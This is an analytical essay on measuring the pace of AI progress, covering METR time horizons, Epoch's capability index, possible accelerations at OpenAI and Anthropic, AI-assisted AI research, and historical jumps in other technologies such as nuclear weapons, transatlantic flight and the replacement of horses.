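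Longer tasks would give benchmarks some room again, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to try it. METR also worked with Epoch on MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but a METR researcher said models seemed to have partly saturated it while it was still in development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's newer suite, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

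### Does the limit vanish if models have to be reliable?

After METR published the Mythos result, Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos had reached the limit only because METR asks for 50% success. He wrote that plenty of room would remain at 80% and even more at 95%. Marcus regards reliability as the central problem with generative AI, and a graph that requires success only half the time doesn't measure it.

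The figures for 80% success support the first part of this. *tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), reports that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, up from a previous best of 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached a little over an hour. Mythos reached over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, which relays the figure from the business-school professor Ethan Mollick. METR's set has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, so a three-hour horizon is well inside its range.

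But the 80% horizon may soon outgrow METR's tasks too. It grew at least sevenfold in about eight months, from GPT-5 to Mythos, and another sevenfold rise would take it past 20 hours, where METR has almost no tasks. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the measured horizon much more than it changes the rate of improvement. Between the same two models, the 50% horizon also rose about sevenfold, from 2 hours 17 minutes to at least 16 hours, though this comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between. METR finds very similar trends at the two success rates, and Marcus agrees that the graphs have the same general shape.

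The problem at the top of the range also affects the 80% figures, because METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve. METR found that the failures on easy tasks that inflate the 50% horizon also tend to lower the 80% one. This seems to have happened with Opus 4.6, which had a fitted 80% horizon of a little over an hour but succeeded 94% of the time on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours long. Some of the room that Marcus points to may therefore result from how the curve is fitted.

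At higher success rates, the curve becomes even less useful. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the same formula gives about 5 minutes for 95% success and 19 seconds for 99%. The 5-minute figure is hard to reconcile with a 94% success rate on much longer tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of faulty instructions or scoring, a perfect model couldn't reach 99%. Marcus is right that nobody has shown how fast models are improving at that level, but part of their apparent room for improvement comes from faulty tasks, as it does on MMLU.

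Evidence from real work gives Marcus's argument more support. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for work inside AI companies. For matched models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, both sets of figures use the same success rate, so reliability alone can't explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from the difference between tidy test tasks and everyday work, and adding harder tasks of the same kind to a benchmark wouldn't fix that.

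## What trends across frontier models show

Any one benchmark saturates within a few years, so measures that span several generations of models are better for judging the pace of AI progress. Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived in late 2024. In November 2026, METR reported that another acceleration had begun at Anthropic in late 2025. Both accelerations look more like changes in the rate of progress than one-time jumps in capability, and researchers disagree about their causes.

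### Epoch's index since 2023

Since September 2024, the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. All 13 record-setting models are within 2.2 points of the 14-point-a-year trend line, or about eight weeks of progress.

The slower rate is much less certain. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that the record rose by only a third of a point in the following year, when Claude 3 Opus came out. In the year after that, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year in which the record barely rose with one in which it rose almost as fast as it later did with reasoning models. If the line started in February 2024, reasoning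 models would appear to have progressed about a quarter faster than non-reasoning models, instead of more than twice as fast.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Scores rose about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after. The analysis used data from as far back as December 2021, which Epoch considers highly uncertain. A break date estimated from so few models could easily be wrong by several months, but if April is right, reasoning models can't fully explain the speedup.

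In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the scores of later models, then added one more model to the early data and repeated the process. It preferred the curves whose predictions had the smallest errors over the following six months.

Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best on three of the measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But some smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't prove that the change was abrupt.

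The fourth measure, based on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because computers can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

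### How far ahead o1 was

OpenAI's full version of o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.67 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best new model without reasoning, came out the same month and scored 135.16. The gap of 7.5 points equals about 1.25 years of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year.

AI Impacts only records discontinuities of more than ten years of progress, and o1's jump was about an eighth of that size. To qualify, o1 would have needed a score of about 195, 21 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost two years later.

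The figure of 1.25 years comes from treating reasoning models as a new series and comparing o1 with the best model of the old one. If all models belong to one series, the record before o1 was 136.64, which o1-mini had set in September. By AI Impacts' formula, o1 then made a year of progress in three months, which puts it about nine months ahead of the trend. The same formula puts o1-mini about 11 months ahead. The arrival of reasoning models can therefore be counted as either one jump of 15 months or two smaller jumps.

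The result also depends on the old rate. At the 11 points a year that non-reasoning models gained from February 2024, o1's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash shrinks to eight months. The scores are uncertain too, especially for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose 90% interval runs from 124 to 137. Even if Gemini's true score was at the bottom of its interval and o1's was at the top of its own, the gap would be just over three years.

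These figures are valid only if an ECI point represents the same amount of progress at 135 as at 142. If it doesn't, o1 still ranks as the best model of its day, but its lead can't be expressed in years.

### METR's doubling times

In January 2026, METR used a revised set of tasks, version 1.1, to recalculate how quickly the time horizon doubles. The estimate depends strongly on where the trend starts.

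| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, without any change in the models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. (The first row hardly changed because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and reused their old results.)

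The new tasks don't explain the acceleration, because the pace since 2024 is about one and a half times the pace since 2023 with either set of tasks. The exact rates are less certain. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and it gives no interval for the period since 2024.

Some of the acceleration may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so models can cross that range quickly. They crossed most of it between May 2024 and February 2025, when the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to nearly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 12 weeks. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled about every 16 weeks, which is slower but still much faster than the long-run trend of 28 weeks.

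Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would take it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours.

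Faisal, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, on the new and much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced on 20 November 2026. That is longer than the 89 days METR had found for the period since 2024. Because the tasks are different, this doesn't show that progress has slowed, but it isn't a sign of further acceleration either.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested judgement, with worse results. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results show that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but it would take repeated tests to measure how fast their judgement is improving.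 For now, people who use AI for programming can point to a steep trend, but there is no comparable graph for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

### Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

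The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the overall figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

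When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Trends in public scores are just as sensitive to how they are analysed. On Epoch AI's figures, the overall frontier rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which shows no acceleration. If the dividing line is instead GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months after GPT-5 and scored barely higher, the rates are 13 points a year before and 18 after, an acceleration by a factor of 1.4.

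Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also be explained by a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out that explanation. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

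METR guesses that AI itself causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was redacted. It notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

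How companies describe such numbers can add to the disagreement. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

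The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, so the true figure could be above or below it.

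This acceleration would not count as a discontinuity of any notable size under AI Impacts' definition. A company that progresses at 1.9 times its old rate is 0.9 years ahead of its old trend after one year. It would need about 11 years to get ten years ahead, and could do so without any single model standing out.

### One break for each company

nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the breaks of 2024 and 2025 were the same event at two companies. When OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, OpenAI overtook its rivals, so the overall frontier became nearly the same thing as OpenAI's own trend. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025. On this account, each company had one roughly twofold acceleration, with steady progress before and after it. If the whole frontier had doubled its speed twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as in early 2024.

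The frontier is the highest score any company has reached, so its growth can speed up even when no company's does. Suppose company A scores 100 and gains 10 points a year, while company B scores 90 and gains 20. The frontier rises by 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, when B overtakes A.

A similar effect appears in revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 8 in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing by a factor of three to four a year and Anthropic by a factor of ten, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total.

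Epoch's public scores allow a rough check of nostalgebraist's claim, using only the first and last record-setting model in each period.

| Company | Models | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before its break | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI, after | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | 16 |
| Anthropic, before its break | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 |
| Anthropic, after | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 22 |

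These rates support the claim that the two companies sped up at different times. Anthropic's models were already improving quickly in 2024, and their rate of progress didn't clearly change when OpenAI's reasoning models appeared. But the calculation puts OpenAI's acceleration at about eightfold instead of twofold because it starts with GPT-4, which was far ahead of OpenAI's earlier models. Starting earlier would make the old rate much higher.

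The size of Anthropic's acceleration also depends heavily on which model the calculation ends with. Claude Opus 4.8 came out only 12 days before Fable 5 and scored almost 5 points lower. If the calculation ends with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's later rate is 16 points a year, which is 1.3 times its earlier rate instead of 1.7 times.

nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which developers reward models for reaching correct answers. Anthropic would simply have got there later. In favour of this, nobody attributed the 2024 break to AI coding agents, which weren't yet good enough to help much. It would be odd if two such similar changes had unrelated causes.

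The timing counts against this explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch classifies as a reasoning model, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's trend steepened. nostalgebraist's account therefore requires that the scale of the training mattered more than its introduction. This is possible, since a company can spend little on training its first reasoning model and much more on the method later. Epoch also notes that reasoning models arrived together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so "reasoning" may be a label for several changes.

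### AI speeding up AI research

METR's explanation for most of the recent acceleration is that Anthropic's researchers now have much better AI tools. This would require an enormous effect on their work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows with a simple model. (Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

Cotra treats capability as the product of the computing power used for training and the efficiency with which researchers use it. If AI research tools improve only efficiency, then efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double. Suppose each factor used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four while computing power still contributes one, efficiency must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast. If efficiency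 used to contribute two thirds of the total, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Improving efficiency takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of efficiency gains ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of progress requires nine times as much labour. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for AI's contribution, which implies four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

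The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. Tripling the rate would take about five times as much labour if labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of one half, and 39 times as much if it were 0.3.

Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Writing code faster also doesn't shorten a training run that takes weeks.

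METR's finding surprised some forecasters but matched what others expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. The extra 0.7 is about 80% of the extra 0.9. Under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, from less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 was below 4%. Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising and made only small changes.

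METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's can both be partly right. METR itself thinks non-AI factors probably helped start the acceleration. Larger-scale reinforcement learning could have produced better coding agents in late 2025, and those agents could then have kept progress fast when it would otherwise have slowed.

### Newer tests that exaggerate the change

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) suggests that part of the 2024 acceleration may come from newer benchmarks that separate models more sharply. METR's time horizon relies on similar tasks, so its agreement with Epoch's index doesn't rule this out.

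The flat result on WeirdML fits Lewis's suggestion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that reasoning training helped with some kinds of task more than others. Lewis's suggestion explains the 2025 break less well. Epoch scores every company's models on the same scale, so a change in the tests should affect all the companies' trends at about the same time. If Anthropic sped up a year after OpenAI, something about Anthropic's models probably changed, although a company that began training for particular kinds of test could produce a similar pattern.

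### Internal models and public releases

Public scores reflect when companies release models, which may be long after they build them. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month, and the company releases each model six months after building it. If the company then eliminates the delay, its public scores gain an extra six points at once, even though research hasn't sped up. A growing delay makes progress look slower and can hide a real acceleration. Even a constant six-month delay makes every change in the trend appear six months late.

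This could matter for Anthropic, whose staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Epoch's September data don't include a score for that model, so its progress appears on the public frontier only with later models. The 5-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 shows how much progress can reach the public record in less than two weeks. METR avoided most of this problem by using internal models, but only for one company.

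### How to tell the explanations apart

A one-time change in training should make the trend line steeper but still straight, while AI that speeds up its own development could make the line keep getting steeper. Suppose Anthropic's public record is now rising by 24 points a year. At a constant pace, it would gain 12 points in six months and 24 in a year. If the pace doubled steadily over the year, the gains would be 15 and 36. Epoch's forecast for a single new model is uncertain by about 4 points in one direction and 6 in the other, so a difference of 3 points after six months would prove little, but a difference of 12 after a year would be easy to detect.

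Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about what the frontier would have reached by its release if it had risen 28 points a year since Fable 5, twice the usual rate. But one model can't establish a new trend, and a company might also get such a score by training one unusually large model.

A line that stays straight wouldn't rule out AI assistance. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the faster pace. Researchers would need to look at the inputs as well as the scores. If Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning rose sharply in late 2025, just before its models began improving faster, that would support nostalgebraist's explanation. If computing power grew at its usual rate while researchers completed many more successful experiments, that would support METR's. Controlled trials, in which some researchers work without the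 newest models, would measure the effect of AI more directly.

To test Lewis's suggestion, researchers could instead recalculate the trends using only benchmarks that existed before September 2024 and still have room for improvement, or using tasks that developers haven't trained for. If the 2024 break disappeared on several such sets, the original benchmarks would be the likely cause.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed METR its figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each. These figures could help explain the 2025 break by showing whether a change in training came before the acceleration, but most of the evidence that METR found most useful is not public.

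## How often other technologies have jumped

Frontier AI models have been measured for only a few years, so some researchers use the history of older technologies to estimate how likely a leap is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. More than half of the trends contained at least one advance equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Only ten events clearly put one of these measures more than a century ahead of its trend.

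### How AI Impacts found its cases

The researchers collected about 90 suggested examples of abrupt progress. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They then looked for historical data on related measures, but did not start or did not finish examining about 50 of the suggestions.

Korzekwa (2020), who worked on the study, uses the George Washington Bridge to show how the researchers measured the size of a jump. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span of a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres to 564, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

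| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years and clearly off trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The last column leaves out jumps from trends so noisy or sparse that a surprising data point means little. Its 14 jumps came from ten events, because one event can affect several measures.

Some of the ten had little practical effect. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. But some famous inventions barely show up in the data. For example, AI Impacts found no jump in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived.

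### Nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic flight

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added 11 more doublings at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, and at more than 3,000 years under other reasonable assumptions about the past trend.

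There is no sign that the jump to nuclear weapons suddenly made explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to produce for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development costs. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) suggests why the jump in explosive power was so large. Nuclear sources typically store about 100,000 times as much energy per unit of weight as chemical ones, and even the weakest nuclear source stores a thousand times as much as the strongest chemical one. Any working nuclear explosive would therefore have been a large jump in power, even if physicists came to understand the atom gradually.

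Anyone who uses the atomic bomb as a model for AI needs a reason to expect a similar gap between present methods and some future one. 19th-century physicists had a clue that a far greater source of energy existed, because no source they knew of could have kept the sun shining for as long as geologists thought the Earth had existed. It is much less clear that human brains are a comparable clue about intelligence, since they might differ from today's AI mainly in degree.

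In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Their modified bomber averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump in crossing speed equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Grace attributes the jump to aeroplanes reaching the range needed to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, and all of those gains entered the record at once when their range became long enough.

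Steady progress in the speed and range of aircraft therefore produced a jump in crossing speed, and someone who followed aviation could have predicted it. The coding agents of late 2025 may have made a similar jump when their reliability passed a threshold.

### How low the base rate is

AI Impacts described the base rate of large discontinuities as "extremely low" before finishing its investigation, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the full count, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, "though still not that common". On average, each trend had one clear jump of more than a century's progress per thousand years. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress.

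AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Other features of the study could make jumps look too rare. The researchers examined some trends for only short periods, and long ancient stretches with little data lower the rate per year. They also excluded any point with fewer than two earlier points for comparison. Grace at first took the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the team later found many jumps where it wasn't particularly looking for them. The choice of jumpy trends is probably the largest of these biases, but nobody has checked by studying a random sample.

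The count also depends on the assumed shape of past progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Jumps often came with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductors by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign of faster progress to come. OpenAI's o1, a much smaller jump, also arrived around the start of a steeper trend.

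### Sudden advances in electronic components

A study from October 2026 seems to show the opposite, that technology normally improves through sudden advances. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) analysed about 1.74 million products from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. They define a capability as one numerical attribute of one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips, where a higher or a lower number is better. They chose 29 capabilities for detailed study.

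For each capability, M'Hamdi and Jeong took the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted an advance as substantial if the frontier had improved by a factor of more than about 1.26 since the last year with data. They grouped consecutive years of substantial advance into episodes, and 49 of the 63 episodes lasted a single observed year. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied on average 79% of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

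| | AI Impacts | M'Hamdi and Jeong |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | 38 trends in many technologies | 29 attributes of electronic components |
| What counts | More than 10 years ahead of trend | Improvement by a factor of about 1.26 |
| Time step | From one data point to the next, sometimes centuries | Usually one year |
| Baseline | Past rate of progress | Previous best value |

Both results can hold for the same technology. Suppose manufacturers' ability to make a component improves by 10% every year, but they release a better top product only every third year. The frontier stays flat for two years and then rises by 33%. Every episode lasts one year, and all of the gain comes in the first year of each three-year period. AI Impacts' formula gives these steps a size of zero, as it does for any regular series of steps. To count as a ten-year discontinuity, a component with this history would have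 to improve by a factor of 2.9 in a single year.

The 79% figure is less striking given how M'Hamdi and Jeong chose the periods. Every period starts with an advance, which favors the first year over the other two. In the wider set of 204 capabilities they used for forecasting, about 11% of yearly observations contained an advance. If equally large advances came at random at that rate, with no progress in between, the first year would supply about 89% of the gain on average, and about 89% of episodes would last one year. So the real advances are no more concentrated than rare, unrelated events might be. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they haven't compared their results with models of smooth progress or rare events. They also note that their running record necessarily moves in steps, and that gaps in the data can put several years of progress into one observation.

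The results are still good evidence that buyers of these components see long plateaus and short bursts. The bursts are also hard to forecast. When M'Hamdi and Jeong added 20 indicators of competition and product variety to a model based on each frontier's history, its predictions got worse in 15 of 19 years.

METR's time horizon, AI's best-known trend, looks smoother by this standard. It has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, so every year includes a substantial advance. At a steady rate, the whole period would count as one long episode, and the first year of any three-year stretch would supply a third of the gain on a log scale.

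### Cars and horses

Engines improved for a long time before they replaced horses. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) quotes an essay that dates the first steam engines to about 1700 and estimates that engines got 20% better every decade for the next 200 years. For the first 120 of those years, horses were unaffected. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

Slow, steady improvement can cause this kind of replacement because buyers compare two options. An engine that improves 20% a decade goes from 10% worse than a horse at a given job to 10% better in about 11 years. If most jobs need roughly the same performance, most owners will want to switch within those years, even though the engine is improving no faster than before. If the performance needed varies a lot between jobs, the switch will take longer. The American decline averaged about 11% a year, which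 was sudden compared with the history of engines, but it took two decades.

Gradualists point out that people built many poor cars before they built good ones, and they expect the same of AI. Their critics reply that this gradual improvement did not protect people who had invested in horses. They add that an inferior technology attracts little money, so its progress may speed up once it overtakes the older one and draws more investment.

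The example shows that a technology can improve smoothly and still abruptly replace whatever it competes with. It doesn't show that measures of transport as a whole, such as the cost of moving a ton of goods, jumped when cars took over. For AI, the equivalent of the horse population might be the number of people employed in a particular job. Nobody could tell from a graph of benchmark scores when that number will fall without also knowing what score the job requires.

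### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a leap is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have the same main parts.

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe human ancestors' brains themselves as getting slightly bigger and better one step at a time. They compare the result to nuclear fission, where the growth of the reaction depends on whether each neutron produces slightly more or slightly less than one new neutron. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and each produces 0.99 on average, about 43 are left after 1,000 rounds. If each produces 1.01, there are about 21 billion.

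Gradualists see a similar threshold in culture. They think human ancestors reached a point where each generation could add more knowledge than it lost, and knowledge then accumulated until people could build spacecraft. AI Impacts likewise thinks that humans may owe their success more to group intelligence, through innovations such as language, than to superior individual minds. Both sides describe a gradual change that crossed a threshold, but they disagree about whether the threshold lay in individual brains or in what people could pass on to each other.

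The difference matters because language models learn from human writing from the start. If the human leap came from gaining access to accumulated culture, AI has already had much of that benefit and can't suddenly gain it again. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI. They suggest that better long-term memory or the ability to build smarter AI could be one instead. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* (If Anyone Builds It), they also argue that nobody could have identified the critical point just by looking at primate brains. This is a fair warning against being confident that no threshold lies ahead, but it isn't evidence that one is close.

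*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply, that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, into two parts. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along. AI Impacts infers that there would then probably have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat worse versions of human abilities. This is plausible but nearly impossible to test.

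The other part is that AI developers, unlike evolution, continually select for usefulness. Companies do this when they choose and refine their products, but pretraining selects for predicting text, and many useful abilities emerge as by-products, much as technology was a by-product of evolution. Developers can test for these abilities and build on them quickly, which makes a long-overlooked leap less likely, but still possible.

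### Which technologies AI resembles

AI Impacts' data can give very different base rates for the same period of AI progress. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set records on Epoch's index. If large, clear jumps happen once per thousand years, the chance of one in that period was about 0.2%. If each new data point has a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, it was about 17%. The first figure assumes that jumps depend on how much time passes, and the second that they depend on how many advances people make. AI has had many advances in a short time, so the choice between these assumptions matters far more than it would for bridges. Neither figure covers jumps of only a year or two, which would already be large for AI.

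The estimate also depends on the type of measure. AI Impacts separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its overall purpose or value. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A score on a single benchmark is arguably more like a feature, and a broad index more like overall performance. If so, we would expect from this record that individual benchmarks will jump more often than broad indices, and the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 fits that pattern.

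Competition may also make progress smoother. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic rose in small steps while shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, the title for the fastest passenger liner. It rose in larger steps once aeroplanes held it and fewer people seemed to be trying to break it. AI Impacts considers this weak evidence that jumps are more common where people pay less attention. AI companies compete intensely on widely watched measures, so this evidence favours gradual progress in AI.

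The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, contained no jump of more than ten years. But two trends are a small sample, and the image-recognition data began only two years before AlexNet, the neural network that transformed the field in 2012.

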